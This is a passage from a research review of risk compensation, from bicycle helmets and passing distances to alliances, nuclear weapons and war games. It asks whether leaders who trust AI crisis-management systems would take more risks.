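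This experiment had 20 people in each group, which gave it slightly less than an even chance of detecting a rise in risk-taking as large as the one in Bath, so its failure to find one is weak evidence against the original. The near-identical questionnaire scores are more of a problem for Gamble and Walker, because both teams used the same questionnaire. Schmidt and colleagues say they dealt with the faults that Radun and Lajunen identified, and they did report how they recruited people and checked for suspicion. But they describe the study as single-blind, meaning only the participants were blinded, so the objection about experimenters' expectations applies to both experiments.

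Priming remains possible, but very little evidence supports it. Two laboratories have tested a total of 120 people, using different games and getting different results, and nobody in either study could lose more than a few cents.

### Riding downhill without a helmet

Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011) and Fyhri and Phillips (2013) ran experiments on real bicycles, comparing the same cyclists with and without a helmet and using downhill speed to measure risk-taking. According to Gamble and Walker, people who normally wore a helmet rode more cautiously without one, but people who didn't normally wear a helmet rode no faster when they put one on.

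This pattern has at least two explanations. Habitual users may have come to ride faster over years of wearing a helmet, and reversed that compensation when they rode without one in the experiment. Or the people who buy helmets may be cautious people who slow down without one because they feel exposed, as Henderson did when his daughter took off her seat belt. If so, they may ride no faster with a helmet than they would if they had never owned one.

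The result for non-users is more useful for judging a helmet law or publicity campaign, because either would put helmets on people like them. It suggests that they won't speed up at once. A short experiment can't show whether they would speed up after a year, once they had come to trust the helmet, as Wilde would expect.

The cyclists also rode both with and without a helmet, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers were testing. In the 2013 study, everyone had to ride with one hand to bring out any difference between the two conditions. This made the ride more frightening than an ordinary commute, so the results may exaggerate how much habitual helmet users slow down in everyday life.

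Other studies of speed have had mixed results. In their review of earlier work, Vertlib and colleagues cite Schleinitz and colleagues, who found that helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed. In another study they cite, men rode significantly faster with a helmet but women did not. A third found that motorcyclists in helmets tended to ride faster, after the researchers controlled for riders' awareness of risk. As with the speeds in Ohio, an average across all riders could hide compensation by a few.

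### How motorists treat a cyclist in a helmet

A helmet could also put a cyclist in more danger without changing how the cyclist rides. Motorists can see it, and they may take less care around someone who looks protected. This differs from risk compensation by the wearer, since the person who takes the extra risk is not the person who has the protection. (In a crisis between states, the onlooker would be a rival government.)

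Walker (2007), in *Drivers overtaking bicyclists*, tested whether drivers pass closer to a cyclist who is wearing a helmet. He rode 320 kilometres around the English cities of Salisbury and Bristol on a bicycle with a hidden distance sensor, and every few kilometres he changed his distance from the kerb and whether he wore a helmet. He recorded 2,355 vehicles overtaking him, and they passed an average of 8.5 centimetres closer when he wore the helmet. Wearing it also raised the odds of a pass being in the closest quarter, rather than the widest quarter, by about 40 per cent.

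Walker suggested two explanations. Drivers might think hitting a helmeted cyclist would do less harm, which would be a form of risk compensation in response to someone else's protection. Or they might think a helmeted cyclist is experienced and unlikely to swerve, so a collision is less likely. He doubted that most motorists would find any collision acceptable, and an earlier British study had found that drivers often regard helmeted cyclists as more sensible and predictable.

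A second test supports the idea that drivers respond to how predictable a cyclist looks, though it doesn't prove it. Walker rode along one stretch of road in Salisbury, sometimes wearing a long wig so that drivers behind him would take him for a woman. Over 281 passes, drivers left about 14 centimetres more room when he wore the wig. A wig gives no protection, so they were reacting to something else. They may have thought women less predictable, but they may also have been polite, or have thought a woman would be more badly hurt.

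Radun and Lajunen's criticism of the Bath experiment applies here too. The drivers didn't know they were in a study, but Walker did, and he expected a particular result. If he glanced over his shoulder more often when bareheaded, for example, drivers might have expected him to turn and given him more room. This is conjecture, but adding a second rider who didn't know the study's purpose would have been an easy safeguard.

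### A dispute over what counts as close

*Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* (Olivier and Walter, 2013) re-analysed Walker's data on the 2,355 passes. After adjusting for vehicle size, city and distance from the kerb, it put the difference in clearance with and without a helmet at 5.8 centimetres instead of 8.5. Nearly all of the change comes from riding position, because Walker had spent more of his bareheaded time close to the kerb, where vehicles gave him the most room. Position made much more difference than the helmet did, since riding a metre further out reduced his clearance by about 28 centimetres.

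Their main objection was that most of these passes were not dangerous. Many road-safety bodies recommend that drivers leave a cyclist at least a metre, and passes closer than that were rare with or without a helmet. The following shares come from their counts.

| Distance from bicycle to vehicle | With helmet (1,149 passes) | Without helmet (1,206 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 5.2% | 4.1% |
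| 1 to 1.5 m | 45.6% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 to 2 m | 39.6% | 42.1% |
| 2 m or more | 9.6% | 14.9% |

After the same adjustments, the odds of a pass closer than one metre were 13 per cent higher with the helmet, but the difference was not statistically significant. Olivier and Walter concluded that the helmet made no difference to close passing.

Walker and Robinson (2019), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, replied that the whole distribution of passes had moved towards the cyclist by 0.23 standard deviations, about the same as the original 8.5 centimetres. They also argued that the one-metre test had too little statistical power, and that a slightly different definition of "close" would have reversed the conclusion.

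They are right that Olivier and Walter's test had too little statistical power. Only 109 of the passes were under a metre, and the margin of error runs from 24 per cent lower odds with a helmet to 68 per cent higher, so the data are consistent with a substantial increase in close passes. They calculate that a reliable test for a small increase would have needed about 14,000 passes. When they raised the threshold for a close pass to 1.5 metres, the odds of one were 21 per cent higher with a helmet, a statistically significant difference.

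Olivier and Walter are also wrong to claim that the large size of Walker's sample raised the risk of a false positive. If helmets make no difference, the usual test gives a false positive about one time in twenty, whether it covers 200 passes or 20,000. A large sample can detect differences too small to matter, which is a fair but separate concern here.

The difference matters only if moving a typical pass a few centimetres closer also makes collisions more common. Walker and Robinson think it may, on the theory that near misses and collisions lie on a continuum. The table is ambiguous. The largest proportional change is in very wide passes, which fell by about a third, and losing some of those may do no harm. There were too few collisions to settle the question. A bus and a lorry each hit Walker during the study, both times while he was wearing the helmet, but the two closest passes in the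 data happened while he was riding without it.

Even a large effect on overtaking would probably leave the cyclist better off with a helmet. In a survey that Walker cites, overtaking collisions made up almost 13 per cent of police-recorded bicycle accidents in one British region. If helmets made those collisions 50 per cent more common, a much bigger effect than anyone has shown, recorded accidents would rise by 6 or 7 per cent. A helmet that cuts the chance of a serious head injury in a crash by two thirds would still prevent more than 60 per cent of such injuries. The gain would be smaller for deaths, because overtaking causes a larger share of them. The cyclist would also suffer slightly more injuries to parts of the body that a helmet doesn't cover.

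### Weighing the helmet studies together

*Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty, 2023) summarises several large reviews of crash data. The review by Olivier and Creighton, which covered 40 studies, found that helmets reduced the odds of any head injury by 51 per cent, of a serious one by 69 per cent and of a fatal one by 65 per cent. Helmets made almost no difference to neck injuries.

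If these figures are right, the break-even formula implies that cyclists in helmets would have to crash about twice as often to cancel the benefit for head injuries overall, and more than three times as often for serious ones. No study of cyclists' speed or of passing distances suggests an increase near that size. For arms, legs and necks, the break-even increase is zero, so any extra crashes would mean more injuries.

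The reviews share a weakness with the seat belt studies that Maheshri and Winston criticised. They compare injured cyclists with other cyclists who crashed, so they can't show whether wearing a helmet made a crash more likely. If helmeted cyclists also have milder crashes because they ride more carefully, the reviews overestimate how much helmets protect.

Helmet laws provide a rough check on risk compensation, because the number of deaths after a law includes those caused by any extra risks that people took. Büth and colleagues cite a study that found a 46 per cent fall in fatal bicycle crashes after Australia introduced its law, though some of that fall could reflect people cycling less. In the United States, according to Vertlib and colleagues, one analysis linked state helmet laws for motorcyclists to a drop of 29 to 33 per cent in deaths. Neither result rules out modest risk compensation,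 but if it had cancelled all of the helmets' protection, the laws would not have reduced deaths.

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) is the only systematic review of whether cyclists in helmets behave differently. It covers 23 studies based on surveys, crash records or experiments. Eighteen didn't support risk compensation, two did and three had mixed results. In ten studies, people who wore helmets cycled more safely than people who didn't.

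The lopsided count is weaker evidence than it looks. A study can fail to support risk compensation because it was too small to detect any, and counting studies gives a small survey the same weight as a large experiment. The ten results that link helmets to safer cycling may arise because careful people are more likely to buy a helmet, and they would probably ride carefully without it. Such comparisons could also hide real compensation, because a cautious cyclist might ride a little faster with a helmet but still more safely than someone who doesn't wear one.

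The field is small, and its two sides know each other well. Radun and Olivier, who had each published a critique of Walker's work, were among the four reviewers, and Walker was an author of two of the studies most often cited against them. This doesn't make either side wrong, but it is a reason to prefer arguments that anyone can check against the data, such as those about passing distances.

By contrast, Vertlib and colleagues report in a more recent study that cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who said they didn't wear one. But people who always wear a helmet may also ride further and on busier roads, where risky situations are more common. Surveys can mislead in both directions, so watching the same person ride with and without a helmet gives better evidence. On that evidence, new users don't suddenly become reckless, but habitual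 users do seem to ride differently without a helmet.

### Roofs and obstacle courses

The signs of compensation are stronger in research on other gear. Morrongiello and colleagues (2007) had children run obstacle courses with and without safety gear, and found that the gear could lead them to take more risks. This is better evidence than the balloon game, because the children could trip or bump into something and the gear protected them if they did. The finding may not apply well to adults, who have had longer to learn what hurts.

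*Because It Can Help Us Maintain Safer Workplaces* (de la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, 2023), the researchers' popular account of their research, describes the most relevant experiment on adults. Participants laid shingles on a real sloping roof while a virtual-reality display made it seem to be 20 feet off the ground. They worked under three levels of protection, which included guardrails along the edge and a fall-arrest system (a rope that stops a worker who slips). With more protection, they stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent more time where they could fall. Their risk-taking rose by as much as 55 per cent.

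The design's strengths are that the researchers controlled the protection and watched people do a practical job in which getting closer to the edge might save effort. But "as much as" gives the largest increase, not the typical one. The participants also knew that there was no 20-foot drop, so they may have treated the edge of the virtual roof much as Streff and Geller's drivers treated a go-cart track.

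Going nearer the edge isn't necessarily a mistake either, because a guardrail exists partly so that people can work there. If time in exposed positions rises by 55 per cent and each minute is as dangerous as before, the equipment has to prevent at least 35 per cent of the harm to leave workers no worse off. A sound guardrail and a rope should prevent far more than that. The arrangement becomes dangerous when a worker relies on a badly anchored rope.

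De la Garza and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they explain the result by a target level of risk, as Wilde would. They treat risk compensation and risk homeostasis as the same thing, but the fact that workers took more risks when better protected doesn't show that their overall risk stayed the same.

They also describe cases in which one safe habit led to another. Managers at one pizza shop told delivery drivers to come to a complete stop at junctions at least 80 per cent of the time, while drivers at another shop helped set the same goal. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped set it also began to use their seat belts and turn signals more. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, people who wore masks outdoors where no rule required it kept further from others than people without masks did.

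De la Garza and colleagues think the feeling of choice made the difference. The mask study can't show this, because people worried about infection would choose both to wear a mask and to keep their distance. The pizza study is a better comparison, but two shops can differ in many ways. It also involved a goal about careful driving rather than a new protective device, so the drivers had no added safety to offset by driving less carefully.

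### Head-and-neck restraints in motor racing

Stock-car drivers face real danger, and NASCAR required all of its drivers to wear head-and-neck restraints. Pope and Tollison found more accidents after the rule took effect. Because no driver could opt out, the increase can't have come from bolder drivers choosing to wear the restraint when others didn't.

In a comparison of races before and after a rule took effect, changes in the cars, the tracks or the scoring could also have led to more accidents.

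Even so, Peltzman's model predicts this rise in accidents when people gain a lot from taking risks and know they are better protected. The drivers were still much safer from injury overall, because the restraint's protection in each crash far outweighed the harm from the additional crashes. The restraint did not protect the cars, so their owners had to pay for more wrecks.

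## Whether protected states take more risks

Governments, like racing drivers, can gain a lot by taking risks. A state that presses a territorial claim, for example, may win the territory. Political scientists have studied whether states press their claims harder once they have strong protection, usually an ally's promise to fight for them or nuclear weapons of their own. This evidence is closer to the claim about AI than the road safety evidence is, because it concerns heads of government taking risks that can lead to war.

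The evidence on protected states is thinner than the evidence on road safety, because wars between states are rare and researchers can't assign allies at random. Most researchers treat each pair of states in each year as one observation. Besides wars, they count militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Both a threatening troop movement and an invasion can count as disputes.

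### How an ally's promise could embolden a state

The political scientist Brett Benson (2013) compares states protected by alliances to insured motorists, who may drive less carefully. He argues that allied states have an incentive to negotiate more aggressively.

In a hypothetical dispute, two states each value a territory at 100. The smaller state has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war over it, and each side would suffer losses worth 15 in the fighting. War is therefore worth 40 − 15 = 25 to the smaller state, so it will accept any settlement that gives it at least 25. Its rival can expect 60 − 15 = 45 from a war, so it will concede up to 55. Any settlement that gives the smaller state between 25 and 55 is better for both than fighting.

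Now a powerful ally promises to join in, which raises the smaller state's chance of winning to 70 per cent. By the same calculation, the smaller state now demands at least 55 and its rival will concede up to 85. The effect depends on how much the smaller state already has. If it has 40, it had no reason to fight before but will now demand more. If it has 60, its rival had a reason to attack before and no longer does. The same promise therefore protects a satisfied state but emboldens a dissatisfied one, which political scientists call revisionist.

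So far, the room for a deal is still 30 points. It shrinks if the ally also bears part of the losses from a war. If the ally takes on 10 of the smaller state's 15 points of losses, the smaller state demands at least 65, which leaves only 20 points. A misjudgement by either side is then more likely to end in war. The ally's share of the losses creates moral hazard. An AI system would bear none of a leader's losses, but a leader who trusted it to keep a war small would also expect to lose less, and the room for a deal would shrink in the same way.

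Moral hazard can also help keep the peace. According to *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, an aggressor may leave a state alone because an ally's resources make that state more willing to fight back.

### Treaties with and without conditions

A protector can limit the danger of an ally taking more risks by promising help only if someone else starts the fight. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson counted 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to an ally. Of these, 139 promised help only if an outside state started the conflict, while 74 promised to defend the ally no matter what.

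Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013), in *Ally provocateur*, tested whether conditions on an ally's promise matter. They used 188,326 observations from 1816 to 2000, each recording whether one state started a militarised dispute with another in a given year. They included only pairs of states that were neighbours or had at least one major power between them. They predicted that revisionist states with an unconditional promise would start more disputes than those with a conditional promise or none.

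They concluded this was right and called the effect dramatic, but their published probabilities hardly differ. The last column below shows the probabilities recalculated from the same model's coefficients.

| Revisionist state's treaty | Yearly chance of starting a dispute, as published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Conditional promise | 32.2% | about 35% |
| Unconditional promise | 32.5% | about 47% |

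The published figures match the result of adding the treaty's effect on an average state to the revisionist state's 32.1 per cent. An average state in the data has only a 0.3 per cent chance of starting a dispute, so doubling its risk adds 0.3 of a percentage point. But the model multiplies odds, and the same multiplier adds far more percentage points to a chance of 32 per cent. The raw counts also suggest a large difference. Revisionist states with an unconditional promise started a dispute in 109 of 159 observations (69 per cent), compared with 1,505 of 3,067 (49 per cent) for other revisionist states.

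I would still be careful with the 47 per cent, because of how the data identify revisionist states. States with that label started a dispute in half of all observations, and states without it in about 1 in 300. I doubt that any independent measure of a government's wishes could separate violent years from peaceful ones so cleanly. The label may come largely from disputes that had already broken out. If so, the comparison mostly shows which side of a quarrel moved first, and is weak evidence of whether the treaty helped cause it.

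Among satisfied states, conditional promises were associated with fewer disputes (0.18 per cent a year instead of 0.31), while unconditional promises made no significant difference. An earlier study by Johnson and Leeds found no sign that defence pacts in general embolden their members. Benson and colleagues say this is because the study combined both kinds of promise, which is a reasonable explanation because conditional promises are more common.

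### Whether allies drag their protectors into war

If promises embolden allies, those allies might drag their protectors into wars. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, looked for this in every American military conflict since 1948, when the United States signed its first peacetime alliance. Over 65 years and with more than 60 allies, he found only five conflicts in which an alliance might have drawn the country in: two crises over Taiwan, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He thought other causes were important in each. He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which the United States restrained an ally or went back on a commitment.

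However, this evidence is about how the protector behaves, while the claim about AI is about how the protected behave. An ally could grow bolder and start a fight that the United States then stays out of. Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, points out that such a case would not appear in Beckley's data, which cover only disputes involving the United States. She counts these missing cases as possible support for Beckley, because they would show that the United States can keep out of its allies' wars, but they could equally be the best examples of allies emboldened by an American promise.

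Lind also objects that Beckley started with 188 disputes but closely examined only the 18 that made up his five conflicts. The Korean War was among the other 170, although American officials argued at the time that failing to fight would damage their credibility with allies in Europe. Lind's objection is a fair criticism of Beckley's conclusion about entanglement, but it doesn't suggest that South Korea had been reckless.

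Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research for the RAND Corporation in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict*. They found that concern for allies and for America's reputation contributed to the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, but they found no case in which the United States fought a war for an ally that had risked conflict because of an American commitment. They also report that states in conditional alliances have generally been less likely to start conflicts.

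Such wars may be absent partly because the protector took precautions. Priebe and colleagues say that the United States allied with states it considered risky, but tried to reduce the risk through conditional terms. It also used military and economic aid to restrain allies, with mixed success. In *The Patron's Dilemma*, a talk on nuclear guarantees, Mehta (2023) said that what makes a guarantee convincing to an enemy also encourages the ally to be reckless. To restrain the ally, the protector has to create some doubt about whether it will help, which also makes the guarantee less convincing to the enemy. A leader who relied on AI would not be restrained by a protector's threat to withdraw its help.

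### Gains without wars

Emboldened states may get more of what they want without fighting. In *The Unforeseen Consequences of Extended Deterrence*, Narang and Mehta (2019) used data on states' behaviour in crises from 1950 to 2000 to study those under a nuclear umbrella, meaning that a nuclear power had promised to defend them. They found no evidence that umbrellas made war, or even two-sided violence short of war, more likely. But states under an umbrella received larger concessions from their opponents, who apparently wanted to avoid a costly fight.

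In the territorial example, when the range of acceptable settlements moves from 25–55 to 55–85, the protected state demands more and its rival gives way without a war. A researcher who counted only wars would wrongly conclude that protection had no effect.

Whether the rival gives way depends on what it knows. A treaty is usually public, but a government might keep its AI systems secret, or its rival might doubt that they work well. Suppose the smaller state believes its AI has raised its chance of winning from 40 to 70 per cent, while the rival still puts that chance at 40. The smaller state demands at least 55, and the rival concedes at most 55. Only a deal at exactly 55 is acceptable to both, even if the smaller state is right about its system.

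Nuclear powers also choose which states to protect, and they may prefer states that already have a strong position in their disputes. Some of the extra concessions could reflect that choice.

### The stability–instability paradox

Allies bear some of the losses in a war, so a protected state's extra risk-taking could reflect moral hazard as well as risk compensation. A state's own nuclear weapons protect it without shifting losses to an ally, so they are a better comparison in this respect.

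The stability–instability paradox is the idea that nuclear weapons deter nuclear war between two states but make smaller conflicts between them more likely. Stability here means that neither side expects a conflict to grow into a nuclear war. Glenn Snyder described the trade-off in the 1960s with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. If both sides are confident that nobody will use nuclear weapons, an ordinary war becomes less frightening and so more tempting. This confidence is very close to a belief in containment, although it comes from mutual fear instead of a machine.

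Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) note in *No paradox here* that Robert Jervis, another theorist of nuclear strategy, eventually rejected the conclusion. He thought a state that started a small war could never be sure of keeping the war under control. If that doubt holds leaders back, an AI system they trust to manage escalation could be dangerous because it removes the doubt.

Nuclear weapons can also encourage small conflicts in a nearly opposite way. Bailo and Goldsmith describe a model by Robert Powell in which using more force improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of nuclear war. Powell applies it to India and Pakistan. India has the stronger conventional forces, but the risk of nuclear war deters it from using them fully, so Pakistan can start a limited conflict that it would otherwise have avoided for fear of a large Indian response. In Powell's model, Pakistan benefits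 from India's fear of escalation. Only Snyder's account, in which both sides are bold because they don't expect escalation, resembles risk compensation.

The usual example is the Kargil War of 1999, in which Pakistan and India fought over Kashmir a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. More than 1,000 people died, but India kept its forces from crossing the Line of Control that divides the region. Specialists disagree about why. Paul Kapur quotes the Indian army chief as saying that the government held back to win international support. Sumit Ganguly thinks that explanation implausible and infers that India held back because it feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith don't think the available evidence can settle the disagreement. They also criticise Kapur for treating a remark by Benazir Bhutto, the former Pakistani prime minister, as an admission that nuclear weapons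 had emboldened Pakistan, when she had said that they deterred war with India.

### Statistical tests of the paradox

Rauchhaus (2009) compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. When both had them, war was far less likely, but the states took more risks in lesser disputes. He concluded that these two findings together supported the stability-instability paradox. When only one state had them, both disputes and war were more likely.

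Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reanalysed the years 1945 to 2000 and found no significant difference between pairs of nuclear states and other pairs in the likelihood of wars or smaller conflicts. Earlier work had implied that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war.

Two corrections changed the results. In an account of the work for the London School of Economics, Bell and Miller (2013) say that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. The rise in smaller conflicts disappeared when they allowed for how often each pair of states had clashed before both had nuclear weapons. Rivals such as India and Pakistan were already fighting before then, so ignoring their history means attributing conflict to nuclear weapons when it came from an existing rivalry.

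No dataset of this kind could have supported a figure like 2.7 million. Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954 to 2010 include only 44 nuclear pairs, which provide 1,115 observations. If, hypothetically, a war started in 1 of every 5,000 observations of ordinary pairs, we would expect about 0.2 wars among the nuclear pairs even if nuclear weapons had no effect. Seeing none would therefore tell us very little. For the same reason, Bell and Miller's result doesn't show that nuclear weapons fail to prevent wars.

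Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict, though not more wars, between pairs of states in which only one had nuclear weapons. They think this is mostly because states expand their interests once they have nuclear weapons and come into conflict with new opponents. They found little sign that states use the weapons as a shield for attacking stronger enemies they had previously been afraid to fight. A state that enters disputes with new opponents resembles the older drivers who travelled further once they had a collision-warning system, in that it takes more risks but handles each one the same way. But governments whose ambitions were already growing may be the ones that build nuclear weapons.

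Bailo and Goldsmith object that both studies compare nuclear pairs with pairs that have no plausible reason to fight, such as Tanzania and Turkey. Nuclear pairs also differ widely from one another, and any average across them depends heavily on one rivalry, India and Pakistan. On Bailo and Goldsmith's index of conflict, which runs up to 7 in these data, India and Pakistan averaged 3.54 a year, while all nuclear pairs averaged 0.25. More than half of the nuclear pairs had no conflict. Five pairs account for well over four fifths of the total, and India and Pakistan alone account for about a quarter, though they provide only 2 per cent of the observations.

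They therefore studied three pairs separately: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each, they combined other pairs of states into a synthetic comparison to estimate how much conflict there would have been without nuclear weapons. Only one of the three fitted the paradox. The synthetic comparison is imperfect, but it is better than comparing India and Pakistan with a pair like Tanzania and Turkey. In a later article, Goldsmith calls the evidence for the paradox "very flimsy".

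That may be too dismissive. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) asks a question closer to Snyder's, since the paradox concerns the stability of a nuclear relationship and not just who owns the weapons. In Trager's model, the probability of conventional war falls sharply when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Trager also uses a new dataset to compare nuclear-armed states by how stable their relations with one another were. This avoids the irrelevant pairs, though there are still few nuclear states to compare.

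Conflict may also have moved to other countries. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked indirect conflicts. Using a new measure that includes them, they find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. If nuclear weapons caused this, it would resemble belted drivers endangering pedestrians, since the harm falls on people in countries without that protection. But nuclear powers also tend to have worldwide interests and money to spend on them, so they might have backed opposite sides in other countries' wars even without nuclear weapons.

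### Missile shields and drones

A missile shield resembles AI-assisted crisis management in some ways that an alliance does not. It is a technical system that works after fighting has begun, and its owner can use it without another government's consent. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts short-range rockets, is the obvious example.

A shield against rockets could plausibly make a government take more risks or fewer. If rockets rarely get through, leaders may order strikes that they would have avoided when retaliation meant many deaths at home. But fewer deaths also mean less public pressure to retaliate, so the same leaders may find it easier to stop fighting. To distinguish these effects, researchers would have to measure separately how often a government starts a round of fighting and how strongly it responds when someone else does. A count of military operations before and after the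 shield would combine the two, and would also reflect the rocket fire that led the government to build the shield.

Drones raise a similar problem. Losing one kills no crew, so a government may be more willing to send one close to a rival's border and less inclined to retaliate if the rival shoots it down. The net effect on the risk of escalation depends on whether the lower risk from each loss makes up for the extra flights. A war game can test how strongly players retaliate for the loss of a drone compared with a crewed aircraft, but it can't show how many more flights real governments would order.

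### States that expect trouble

The studies of alliances and of nuclear weapons agree more than their conclusions suggest. When they find that protected states take more risks, they mostly find it in disputes, demands or indirect fighting, and the evidence for wars is much less clear. Rauchhaus found more wars when only one state had nuclear weapons, but Bell and Miller did not. The alliance studies also suggest that the effect of protection depends on what a government already wants, since unconditional promises seemed to embolden revisionist states but had no clear effect on satisfied ones.

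Nearly all of these studies share a problem, which is that the states with the strongest guarantees may be the ones already closest to a fight. Governments look for protection when they expect trouble, just as people on dangerous roads may be more likely to wear seat belts. Benson and colleagues say a protector may accept the risks of an unconditional promise if its ally faces an imminent threat.

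Comparing allied states with others can be misleading if a larger share of the allied states are threatened. Suppose, for illustration, that threatened states have a 10 per cent chance of a dispute each year and quiet ones have a 1 per cent chance, whether or not they have a treaty. If four fifths of the allied states are threatened but only one fifth of the others are, the average chance will be 8.2 per cent for allied states and 2.8 per cent for the others. Treaties would appear to nearly triple the risk even though they had no effect on it.

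How protectors choose allies and set terms can also bias the results the other way. If they avoid reckless states, allied states will look calmer than they would if any state that asked got a treaty. If they insist on conditions mainly for allies they distrust, risky states will be more likely to have conditional treaties, and those treaties will seem to restrain them less than they do. The overall direction of the bias is therefore uncertain for alliances, but it is clearer for nuclear pairs, where accounting for earlier conflict removed the apparent increase in small disputes.

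Controlling for past disputes helps, but a government may seek allies or nuclear weapons because of a threat that hasn't yet led to a dispute. Seat-belt researchers could use laws whose timing had little to do with road deaths, but nobody has found an equally good natural experiment for alliances or nuclear weapons. The same problem will affect early data on AI. Governments that expect crises will probably be the first to buy systems for managing them. If so, the buyers will have more confrontations than other governments even if the systems have no effect.

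## What crisis simulations with AI advice have measured

Organisers of a war game can assign an AI system to players at random, which avoids the problem of crisis-prone governments buying one first. They can also record every choice the players make. But to test whether leaders take more risks when they have AI, they have to vary the system, or what players believe about it, and measure how much risk the players accept. Several research teams have put AI into a simulated crisis, but few have done both.

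### Cadets with an AI adviser

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were about the same age and had been to university.

Each person had a few seconds to look at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and judge whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

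When the AI was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18 per cent for the public. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was a machine made little difference to them. Neither the amount of testing nor the type of adviser had a significant effect on the public sample.

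The cadets' response to testing suggests that people with military training adjust to what they hear about a system's reliability. But the task measured trust rather than risk-taking, because changing an answer was no riskier than keeping it and nobody had to decide whether to shoot. A version that measured risk-taking would let participants fire and compare how readily they did so with and without a trusted adviser.

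Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training explains the gap between the groups. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, which the researchers consider close enough for this task. The study measured whether people followed bad advice, but not whether they failed to act because a system gave no alert.

They also report that both groups rejected good advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed bad advice. That figure looks inflated, so it is weak evidence that leaders might distrust AI too much to be emboldened by it. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals are close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, 44 per cent of them with an AI adviser, which makes about 519 trials, and the reported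 total is 516. Many people counted as rejecting good advice may already have had the right answer.

Players also trusted machine sources less than human ones in a tabletop exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024), a study of AI in nuclear command. A leader who discounts a system's advice has little reason to take risks based on it, but might still trust a system that controls drones.

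### The Hoover Institution's games

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has run games about AI and escalation for several years. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes the one that comes closest to testing the claim. Its 214 players had backgrounds in universities, intelligence, the armed forces or government, and worked in 48 teams. In the scenario, each team advised the US president while a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait.

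The carrier group had a new AI-enabled weapon. Teams had to recommend a response to the crisis and rules for using the weapon. The organisers randomly told them that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and that its crew had a lot of training or little. If risk compensation were strong, teams with the more accurate weapon and the better-trained crew should have been bolder. Neither treatment had a significant effect on teams' choices. They did respond, in the second half of the game, to whether China was trying to escalate.

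This counts against the claim, but only slightly. With about 24 teams in each group, the game could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as 30 per cent of teams choosing an action in one group and 70 per cent in the other. Every team also had the weapon, so the game can't show whether having it made them bolder. Finally, an accurate weapon is less likely to kill someone by mistake, but it can't stop China from retaliating against a deliberate attack.

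The journalist Joshua Keating played one of China's top military commanders in a Hoover game in autumn 2025. His side had an AI system that could coordinate the defences of all its ships and fire by itself. The system had been 95 per cent accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. In his Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), Keating reports that every group insisted on human approval before the system fired, and kept this rule however dangerous the crisis became.

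The players were clearly reluctant to hand over control, but we can't infer from that how much risk they were willing to take. A leader can insist on giving the final order and still send more ships into a disputed strait because the system will help defend them.

An earlier game of Schneider's, about hacking, produced something more like risk compensation. Players on the brink of nuclear war received a new cyber capability for attacking the enemy's nuclear command. They were told that the extent and duration of its effects were unclear. Schneider reports in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that they still routinely overestimated what it could do, which made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. Players who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use the capability.

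Players who think the enemy can no longer retaliate come close to believing in containment, and they resemble the driver who overrates a weak device. However, Schneider also says that people overrate a technology when it supports what they already want to do. Some players may have decided on a first strike and then talked themselves into trusting the capability. She thinks AI could cause similar overconfidence, but the human evidence she cites comes from young teachers and inexperienced investors.

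### When the rival has the AI

Players may also respond to the other side's AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a game with 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led a fictional nuclear power whose ally had a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival. The organisers randomly divided them into a group that knew how capable the rival's AI was and a group that didn't. Neither group knew that the rival would escalate in every round whatever the players did.

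In the opening round, players who knew about the rival's AI and players who didn't responded with about the same overall force. Those who knew made 10 of the mildest possible moves and the others made 4, which hints at a difference in how they responded. The groups also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. After the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, however, the players who didn't know about its AI chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response.

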